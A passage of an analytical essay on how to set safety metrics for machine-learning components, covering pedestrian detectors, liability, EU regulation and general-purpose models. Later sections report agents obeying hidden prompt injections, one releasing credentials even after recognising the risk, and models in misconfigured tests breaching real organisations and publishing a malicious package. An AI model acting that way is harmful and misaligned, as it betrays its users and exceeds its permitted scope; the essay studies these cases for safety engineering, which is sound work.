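The team should plan for more than 3,000 encounters. If the sensors are independent and miss 1% and 2% of encounters, both will miss the same pedestrian 0.6 times on average in 3,000 encounters, so even this good pair has only a 55% chance of finishing with no joint misses. If the test uses 6,300 encounters and allows up to two joint misses, the pair's chance of passing rises to 87%.

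Recordings can't show how the car would respond to missed detections, so the team also needs closed-loop tests. The scenarios should come from the hazard analysis and include long interruptions in detection as well as scattered misses. These tests show whether the car responds as the linking argument assumes. Passing them doesn't establish a failure rate, because the team chose the scenarios for their danger and not at random.

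The team then has to use operation to test the claim about the system in conditions it failed to imagine. A careful manufacturer would start with safety drivers, then run a few driverless cars in a small area, and expand only while its safety performance indicators stay within their thresholds. Injury crash rates become informative after millions of miles, and death rates only after hundreds of millions.

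### Repeating tests after a model update

Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates among the changes that can undermine a prediction from past operation. If only the detector has changed, the team doesn't need to repeat the second sensor's tests or the track tests of the brakes. It has to repeat the detector's full gate for each condition and run the new model on the car's computer to check its speed and output.

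The team can compare the two versions by replaying the encounters recorded with both sensors and counting the pedestrians that the car would have noticed with the old detector but overlooks with the new one. The zero-failure rule also applies here. If the count is zero in 30,000 representative encounters that the developers haven't used for training, the team can be 95% confident that the update makes the car newly overlook fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000.

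The closed-loop tests also need to be repeated, with a new scenario for every failure the update is supposed to fix. Waymo's second recall in November 2026 is an example. As AutoSpies describes it, a car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to, but moved forward into a collision after passing vehicles hid the officer. Waymo sent its cars a software update for this between mid-September and early November. Detecting a higher proportion of police officers would not necessarily have prevented the crash, since the car had already obeyed the signal. The new test should hide the officer for several seconds and check that the car stays where it is.

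The manufacturer should then release the update to part of the fleet first, because a rise in crashes takes time to detect from the crash record. At its recent mileage and average crash rate, Waymo's whole fleet would have about 11 injury crashes a month, so a doubling would probably show within a month or two. Serious crashes have occurred only about once every 90 million miles, or roughly every five months at that mileage. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, detecting the change could take about two years.

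## How the choice affects agreement among the parties

Someone has to set the limits in a test plan beforehand, for example by deciding that overlooking one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters is acceptable. The developer can't decide that alone. Suppliers, operators, regulators and pedestrians all have a say, or at least a reason to want one.

### What each party can judge

Developers know how they trained a detector and which images it gets wrong. A supplier may know its part just as well but know little about the car it will go into. A robotaxi operator knows where and when its cars drive and hears about every incident. A regulator can demand evidence and order recalls, but would struggle to repeat a manufacturer's tests. Pedestrians usually know least about the technology, though they can say what risk they would accept.

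All the parties can discuss a system requirement. At a public hearing, a resident can object to a limit of one injured pedestrian per ten million miles and ask how many pedestrians human taxi drivers injure over the same distance. To object to a required recall of 0.95, she would need to know how closely a predicted box has to match a person to count as a detection, how many test images showed partly hidden people, and how many missed frames the tracker can make up for.

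An agreement on a system requirement can also remain valid when the design changes. If the manufacturer replaces the camera with lidar, the old recall figure no longer describes anything in the car. If one trained model takes over both detection and planning, there may be no separate detector to score. In both cases the limit on injuries still applies, and the parties don't have to renegotiate it.

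This argument is plausible but rests on reasoning rather than observed negotiations. To test it directly, researchers could give residents, regulators and engineers either a collision rate or a set of component scores, then record whether they reached an agreement and kept to it after a redesign.

People who understand a number may still disagree on it. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites very different answers to how safe automated cars should be. One report popularised the idea that they should be allowed once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Another study found that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

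"Safer than a human driver" also depends on which drivers and which roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. An automated car that was as safe as human drivers on the safest roads would look about five times safer than a human if its manufacturer compared it with people driving on the most dangerous roads. Residents can debate the result of such a comparison, but they need an expert to check the baseline.

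### Criteria that a net comparison leaves out

Even a fair comparison with human drivers is not enough for Koopman and Widen. They want an automated car to satisfy six criteria at once:

- It causes no more harm than human drivers would in comparable conditions and with comparable safety equipment. This is called a positive risk balance.
- It does not transfer risk to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
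- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a human, and it can avoid crashes that other drivers would otherwise cause.
- Its manufacturer follows the industry's safety standards.
- Each of its behaviours is free of unreasonable risk, whatever the overall crash rate.
- Its manufacturer addresses ethical questions, such as transparency and who is accountable for a crash.

Their hypothetical cases show why the first criterion can't replace the others. In one, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and every remaining death involves a car that rolled through a stop sign. They also quote a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The net figure of 900 lives saved doesn't reflect the transfer of risk from people in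 cars to pedestrians.

A net figure can also hide a part that makes the car less safe. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance. Automatic emergency braking reduces this to 80, and switching on the computer driver raises it to 90. The automated car has 10% fewer crashes than ordinary cars, but 12.5% more than the same car with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment.

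A city comparing robotaxis with its existing traffic needs the 10% figure, while a buyer deciding whether to switch on the computer driver needs the 12.5% figure. Both figures are measurements of a whole car, so finding the subsidy requires a second system comparison rather than a detector score.

Existing law also covers more than net rates. According to Koopman and Widen, the American road-safety regulator mostly orders recalls over specific dangerous behaviours, such as Tesla cars failing to stop fully at stop signs. The regulator would have to expand its approach dramatically to ban a vehicle because of its overall crash rate. Courts decide whether a driver was at fault in a particular crash, and a good driving record doesn't excuse running a red light.

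Blame can also distort the count. In an example based on a real robotaxi crash, an automated car turns across the path of a speeding car, predicts that it will slow down, and then stops in its lane. The company argues that the other driver was more at fault, so the injuries shouldn't count against its safety record. Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to beat human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes. If only at-fault crashes counted, a fleet could have twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers and still report none, because the driver behind usually gets the blame.

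These are good objections to a single net number, but they don't favour component metrics. None of the six criteria sets a detector's recall, and most can be written as further requirements on the car. The evidence behind them is also limited, because Koopman and Widen rely largely on invented cases, American law and past crashes to predict what the public will accept. They admit that ruling out risk transfer may reduce the number of lives the technology saves, and some people would surely choose to save the 900.

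Splitting the crash record by group also takes far more driving. If pedestrians died in a fifth of fatal crashes, the car would have to drive about 1.35 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it was no more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers are. That is five times the 270 million miles needed for fatal crashes as a whole. Comparing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a car were equally safe for 20 groups, and each test had an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, at least one group would appear worse off 64% of the time. The parties therefore need to choose the groups before they see the results.

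Component tests are useful here because they are easy to repeat. A developer can run the 300-encounter test with children alone, then with wheelchair users or people in dark clothing. A worse score for one group shows the developer where to look long before crash records could reveal a problem. It doesn't prove that the car will hit more people in that group, since another sensor may detect them.

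### Two kinds of acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion can set a numerical limit, or it can require developers to keep reducing the risk as long as the cost is reasonable. British regulators use a version of the second type, called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The stop-sign assurance case described earlier had a branch for each type of criterion.

The parties may need metrics for both system requirements and components, as with a driverless warehouse vehicle. Forklift drivers watch people's movements, eye contact and hand signals to judge whether someone is giving way. A driverless vehicle that worked similarly would need a trained component to recognise these signals. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave, so the numerical criterion might allow this in at most one of N cases.

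To agree on N, the parties first need a baseline for the vehicle's safety. One option is to allow only a tiny addition to people's existing risk of death, which leads to very strict limits. Another is to require the vehicle to be at least as safe as comparable existing technology, but there may be none that reads hand signals. They could also compare the vehicle with a human forklift driver, which may permit a higher error rate. They then have to derive a limit for the component from the vehicle's limit, and agree how confident they must be after testing that the component meets it.

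ALARP requires a different agreement, about how much money and effort to spend on reducing risk further. Suppose the limit is one false signal in 10,000 cases and the component achieves one in 20,000. A fleet that handles five million cases a year would still have 250 false signals. If more training data would halve that number for €50,000, most people would probably expect the developer to buy the data. At €50 million most would not, and between those figures the developer and the warehouse staff may well disagree. The component already meets the numerical limit, so the limit can't settle their disagreement.

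Neither criterion can replace the other. A sign classifier that misclassifies one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost and still be too dangerous to use in a car without other safeguards. But a fixed limit alone gives a developer no reason to improve a component that already meets it, even when a better method becomes cheap.

An independent test on representative data can support the numerical claim, but for ALARP, developers have to show which improvements they considered and why they stopped, for instance because further changes to the training settings had almost no effect. The parties therefore end up examining individual components in detail for ALARP, even if the numerical limit applies only to the whole vehicle.

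### Component figures in contracts

A company that sells a pedestrian detector can't sensibly promise a collision rate, because it doesn't control the brakes, the speed or the streets. The carmaker needs a metric it can check on delivery. The two therefore have to agree on a metric for the detector itself, whether the supplier developed it for this car or as a safety element out of context.

A contract clause that only requires a detector to find 99% of pedestrians would be a poor one. The detector that Borg and colleagues tested would have met it on the full test set but failed it on partly hidden pedestrians. A usable clause has to specify the test data, the conditions, the distances and the rule for counting a hit. It should also specify who may see the test data before delivery and what happens to the figure when the supplier retrains the model.

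Even under a careful contract, both suppliers in the two-sensor car may keep to their promised miss rates while the car misses more pedestrians than its limit allows, because fog affects both sensors at once. Each supplier can then point to a passed test, and the carmaker can reply that the suppliers knew about the fog.

The carmaker has the weaker position if it assumed that the sensors failed independently and never checked. Neither supplier could have tested that assumption alone, because neither had the other's sensor. The case changes if a supplier knew that its sensor failed in fog and left this out of the safety manual. The parties could avoid part of the dispute by naming the company that has to support each claim in the linking argument. The carmaker would have to support the claim about joint misses, and each supplier would have to provide the recordings needed to check it.

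This division follows from what each party can test, and real contracts may differ. Koopman and Widen discuss liability to the public and do not examine how a supplier and a buyer negotiated a threshold or settled a dispute over one. Evidence from such negotiations or disputes would show whether companies assign the linking argument to anyone.

Responsibility can also fall on a person. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) describe a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can be held responsible for a dangerous outcome, and a "liability gap", in which the legal consequences are hard to assign. They note that in assisted systems, people assume that a human operator closes both gaps.

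The Uber crash in Tempe shows how this can affect the operator. Koopman and Widen identify the technical causes as defects in the tracking software, an expectation that pedestrians would cross only at official crossings, and the disabling of the car's original emergency braking. Investigators found that the test driver wasn't paying attention and that Uber's safety culture was profoundly deficient. Uber settled with the survivors and faced no criminal charge, while the driver received supervised probation after a plea deal. Koopman and Widen use the term "moral crumple zone" for a design that protects a technology by shifting blame to the nearest human.

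An assurance case that relies on a test driver to catch the software's mistakes contains a claim about that driver. That claim needs evidence of how reliably people react after hours without a problem, just as a claim about a sensor needs a measured miss rate.

### Duties that the law attaches to parts

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will attach some duties directly to software. It covers products such as industrial robots and driverless forklifts but generally excludes cars, which have their own approval rules.

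To count as a safety component under this regulation, software must be intended to perform a safety function, and its failure must endanger people. A company must also place it on the market independently, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. Vision software that stops a forklift near people could qualify if a supplier sold it separately, but not if the forklift's manufacturer wrote it only for its own machines. The definition does not depend on the software's recall.

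Some machine-learning software needs an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to check products against the law. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, call for this when a system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, whether a supplier sells it separately or a manufacturer builds it into a machine. The recitals exclude software that can't learn or evolve. Locherer and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether the rule covers a detector that learned from examples but no longer changes in use, although they read it as covering safety components that use machine learning.

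They also report that notified bodies have an accepted, systematic method for assessing conventional software but none for such components. An assessor would like to examine each claim and its evidence separately and conclude that the risk is tolerable without lengthy tests of the complete system. To do that, the assessor needs figures for the components and an argument connecting those figures to the machine's safety.

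The Machinery Regulation leaves much of this connection to the manufacturer, who must assess how the machine's components interact. If a notified body has assessed a separately sold safety component, the machine doesn't need another outside certification solely because it contains that component. An independent assessor may therefore check the vision software while only the forklift's manufacturer checks whether the forklift brakes soon enough after a detection. Other features may still require an outside assessment.

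Retraining can shift responsibility again. Manufacturers must consider foreseen software updates in their risk assessment. A warehouse operator who changes the software in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee must carry out a new conformity assessment if the change creates enough new risk to require significant new protective measures. A contract that lets a customer retrain a detector should therefore specify which changes the supplier has planned for.

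Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a vision system for detecting humans could have fallen under both this regulation and the EU AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes most of that overlap. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

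Manufacturers wanted more time for outside assessments and asked, in the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, for a delay of at least 24 months for the AI systems concerned. The July amendment did not include a delay, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change temporarily leaves AI safety functions in machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules. That is true until the new requirements arrive, but the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Moving machinery out of the Act's main rules therefore creates an additional gap only if the Commission misses its deadline. The postponement affects workers either way, because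 under the original timetable all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027.

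## General-purpose models without a fixed system

The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, designs few of the products that use it. Other companies may build the model into thousands more, from a tutor for schoolchildren to an agent that pays invoices. The supplier of a forklift's vision software can find out how fast the forklift drives and how soon it has to brake, but the model's developer has no such information. The intermediate view therefore cannot be applied, because there is no system requirement from which to derive a limit on the model's errors.

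### Misuse and the limits of refusal

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with few exceptions, you can't tell whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it is used. Leveson made a similar point about valves, but Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse, where the missing context is the user's intent.

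A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The danger is in the linked page, which the model never receives as input. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is therefore to have it refuse to write any emails.

To produce disinformation, a propagandist can similarly ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones did.

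They also use the example of bioterrorism, arguing that instructions for creating pathogens are already on the internet and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the pathogen. Most questions about those steps concern ordinary biology, so guaranteeing that a model never helps a bioterrorist would require it to refuse all questions about bioengineering.

This example is weaker than the other two. It depends on how much a model helps with the hard parts, which can change with every new model. It also requires certainty, which engineers don't expect of other safety measures. A pedestrian detector is worth having even though it misses some people, and a model that refused only the most dangerous questions in biology might prevent some attacks without hindering students much.

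Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is wrong whatever the user intends, such as images of child sexual abuse. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject has consented. They added that refusing to generate any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

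That correction brings them close to Cullen O'Keefe's (2024) reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that the model is sometimes the sensible place to intervene, while in other cases the system or its setting is better. He considers blanket rules in either direction unhelpful.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask whether anyone can call a model safe on its own, while O'Keefe asks where developers should put their effort. Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in training models to refuse and in having testers attack them to find weaknesses, but they think the main defences against misuse belong elsewhere, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They and O'Keefe still disagree about how often the model is the best place to intervene.

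Whether a model should refuse a request depends partly on how many of the people making it mean harm. If fraudsters send one in 10,000 requests for a persuasive email, a model that refused all such requests would turn away 9,999 honest users for each fraudster. If half the people who ask for a nerve gas recipe mean harm, refusing them all would turn away only one harmless user for each dangerous one. The decision also depends on what defences come later. A scanner can catch a phishing email on its way to the victim, but nothing similar can catch a pathogen after its release.

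A developer that runs the model on its own servers can supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identity or employer, because anyone can give a false reason for a request. A verified virologist could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes controls on the training data, changes to the trained model and guards around the deployed system. It recommends combining them because each can fail in its own ways. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone, including a malicious user, can run the model without the guards. The developer then has to rely on controls on the training data and changes to the model.

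### One model in several harnesses

When a model acts as an agent, its safety also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. Even an ability score measures the model and harness together. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, on a benchmark in which models have to work out unfamiliar games.

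The model got the lower score in a standard harness, where it can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It got the higher score in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The second run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

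OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. TNW admits that it and many other outlets compared this with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. OpenAI had already reported in July how much the harness mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

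According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use one for ranking models, but a safety assessment also has to consider the best harness that an outsider could build. A model that fails at a dangerous task in a weak harness might still succeed in a better one, and a single success is enough to show that it has the ability.

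The harness also affects how easily other people can turn an agent against its user. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 128 simulated tasks, each with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent had to process, such as a message or a web page. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, for the four models tested in all three harnesses.

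| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. In one task, the model released new login credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the deployed combination of model and agent framework rather than of the model alone.

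The model matters more in their figures than this suggests. It accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the table, while the harness accounts for less than a fifth and particular pairings of the two account for the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the worst result in every harness, though only by 0.2 points in Hermes. These shares are rough because the table covers only four models and three harnesses, and a different selection could change them a lot. A company could still reduce its risk by changing either the model or the harness.

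*V³AST-Bench* (2026) also supports O'Keefe. It found that coding agents of similar ability could differ greatly in safety, and that weaker models often caused harm whichever harness they ran in. It attributed much of the difference to post-training, the later training stage in which developers teach a model how to behave.

A model that notices an attack may still carry it out. In OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. In at least 29% of runs, therefore, the agent both recognised a risk and did what the attacker wanted. A developer who reported only the 97.9% would give a very misleading impression, much like a recall figure for the Uber car that registered a pedestrian and hit her anyway. (Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the runs. Its verdicts on attack success agreed with fixed checks in about 90% of a sample, so small differences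 in the table mean little.)

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found much smaller effects on average. He tested six models for bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, and collected 60,112 answers. Two of his three harnesses changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to the model in separate calls, lowered it by 7.3 points.

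Some of that drop came from a change in question format. The splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the model answered an open question. Gringras found that this change alone could shift scores by about 5 to 20 points in either direction.

The effects also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the flattery test, the splitting harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average change for the two models was a rise of only 1 point. These tests also measured only the models' answers. Harnesses probably matter more when a model can send messages, change settings or spend money, as in the tests by Bai and colleagues.

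### A test that reached real organisations

On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured and dated from April. One model, Claude Mythos 5, produced a malicious package for PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

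Both the set-up and the models' behaviour contributed to the harm. If the tests had been properly isolated, the same attacks could not have reached anyone outside. Even without that isolation, a model that stopped at the first sign of a real organisation might have done no harm.

Training a model to stop could make a breach less likely, though not impossible, in every system that uses the model, including badly configured ones. Disconnecting the test network from the outside would contain even a model that never stopped, but only in that test. Anthropic could apply both remedies because it was both the developer and the operator in this case. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model can usually change only the set-up.

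### Upstream and downstream safety

Traditional safety engineers and the people who evaluate general-purpose models have mostly worked separately. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the evaluators' work upstream safety. It examines what a model can do in any application, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon or whether it can evade human control. Downstream safety examines a system in its setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it uses when it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

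Upstream testing resembles developing a safety element out of context, which McDermid and colleagues warn is difficult even for ordinary hardware. They describe an electric motor that a carmaker might mount on the rear axle, at each wheel or in several other arrangements. Analysing all the possibilities was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

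To connect the two, they suggest that upstream teams describe the general ways in which models go wrong, which they call deviation classes. Downstream engineers would then work out what each class means in their own system. One class is distributional shift, in which the inputs differ from the training data. For a car that crosses from France into Germany, engineers might ask, for example, whether the road signs are the same size and so can be detected from the same distance.

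Engineers already ask such questions in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), where they consider what would happen if something were missing, unwanted, excessive or of the wrong kind. For example, a model that plans a ship's voyages might leave a shallow stretch out of its calculations or add a stop that nobody requested. Once the engineers have traced these errors to hazards and agreed how rare each hazard must be, they have a system requirement again and can derive a limit for the model from it, as Pai did for taxiway signs.

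The derivation has to allow for failures that the model shares with its safeguards, just as fog can affect two sensors at once. A separate check might miss one unsafe plan in 100 if its failures were independent of the model's, but it might miss half of all unsafe plans if it ran on the same underlying model. McDermid and colleagues raise this problem for any two models trained on the same data, and for the same reason they doubt proposals to use one AI system to assure the safety of another.

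Some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, could affect many industries rather than a single application. McDermid and colleagues would have national AI regulators deal with these risks, while maritime authorities would remain responsible for voyage planning. They also sketch a safety case with separate modules for the general-purpose model, a version adapted to one purpose, the whole system and the ethics of using it. They call the deviation classes speculative, and nobody yet knows whether upstream tests can describe a model's errors precisely enough for a ship's engineers to use.

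### The objection to assessing a model without a use

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that a safety assessment has to address a particular use of a model, rather than the model in general, and compare the risk with a level that society has accepted.

They point to aviation, where authorities approve a particular design against specific requirements. No authority certifies a "generic" vehicle for every environment. Similarly, they argue, a model's score on puzzles or other general tasks is weak evidence that an army can rely on it to select targets.

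The comparison with aviation also supports a limited form of upstream assessment. Authorities issue separate type certificates for engines and propellers. The aircraft manufacturer still has to show that the engine works safely in its design, but the engine maker doesn't have to repeat the whole certification for every aircraft. Similarly, a model developer could test once for errors that matter in many products, such as revealing passwords, provided it stated the test conditions.

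Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger objection about thresholds. They argue that a safety case should show that a system meets an already justified limit, and they criticise Google DeepMind for describing a safety case as a way of setting that limit. They also object to claims that a model won't cause a "catastrophe" when nobody has defined the word or given a tolerable probability. Without such a limit, a developer can report that 10% of attacks succeed, but nobody can say whether that is acceptable.

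They are less convincing about misuse, which they don't count as a safety hazard in the traditional sense. Neither a company that makes a tutoring app nor a shipping line is likely to include bioterrorism in its hazard analysis. If every assessment started from an intended use, dangers that come from the model's general abilities might go unexamined. Someone has to test the model for these dangers before it is built into products, even if the results can't show that any product is safe.

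### Assurance cases for agents

Once a company gives a model tools and a task, the combination is a system for which engineers can write an assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) aims to bring the safety cases of frontier AI developers in line with those in other industries. It sets out a complete argument in Goal Structuring Notation and calls for developers to manage risks throughout a system's life instead of focusing on its release.

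An assurance case is harder to maintain when the system is an AI agent. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume that the product and the evidence stay fairly stable and that people manage the changes. An agent may produce or summarise some of the evidence, and the system may change faster than people can update the argument. The case should therefore record what authority the agent has, which evidence came from AI, what remains unknown and which events would invalidate the argument.

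*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that a safety test of a model can't replace a test of the scientific agent built on it. Some harnesses reduced the model's willingness to help with harmful requests or left it unchanged, but developers can't assume this in advance. The study recommends retesting whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the software that coordinates them changes.

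A linking argument for an online shop's refund agent, for example, would have to include the number of attacks as well as their success rate. Suppose the agent handles a million conversations a year, and 100 of them contain a hidden instruction to pay a refund that isn't owed. If these attacks succeed as often as they did on GLM-5.2 in Nanobot, the shop would make about 13 wrong payments a year, compared with about 55 at the rate for OpenClaw. The shop could set a limit on wrong payments and use it to calculate the highest attack success rate it can tolerate.

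But this calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. In Pai's formula, a model's failure probability depends on how often each input occurs. Unlike pedestrians, who don't try to fool a detector, fraudsters look for words that fool an agent. When they find a message that works every time, they can send it 10,000 times, and the benchmark average no longer predicts the losses.

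The shop therefore needs a limit that doesn't depend on the model. If ordinary payment software caps the total refunds per day, the shop can't lose more than that in a day even if every attack succeeds. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards of this kind for trained components. A cap works well for money because the software only has to add up the refunds. It is much harder to write a simple rule that blocks every harmful email or change to a program but allows the useful ones.

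### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act attaches some duties to models and others to systems. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. They also have to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. This information has a similar purpose to the safety manual for an element out of context.

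Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act links to the abilities of the most advanced models. They have to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks. They also have to protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though developers can contest this and the European Commission can designate other models. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

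Narayanan and Kapoor object that policymakers have no meaningful basis for choosing any particular amount of computation. That amount is a poor measure of danger, since it doesn't show what the model does or where people use it, but a developer can calculate it before the model has any users.

The duties for high-risk systems depend on the system's intended purpose. A company that builds a general-purpose model into software for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the model's developer never considered that use. The company must manage the risks, provide for human oversight and make the system accurate enough for its purpose. A company that uses the same model to suggest recipes has none of these duties.

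The EU has delayed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The recruitment company is entitled to information about the model, but until December 2027 the high-risk rules don't require it to show that its own system works. It can't learn from the developer's documents how the model will rank applicants with the company's instructions and data, so it has to test that combination itself.
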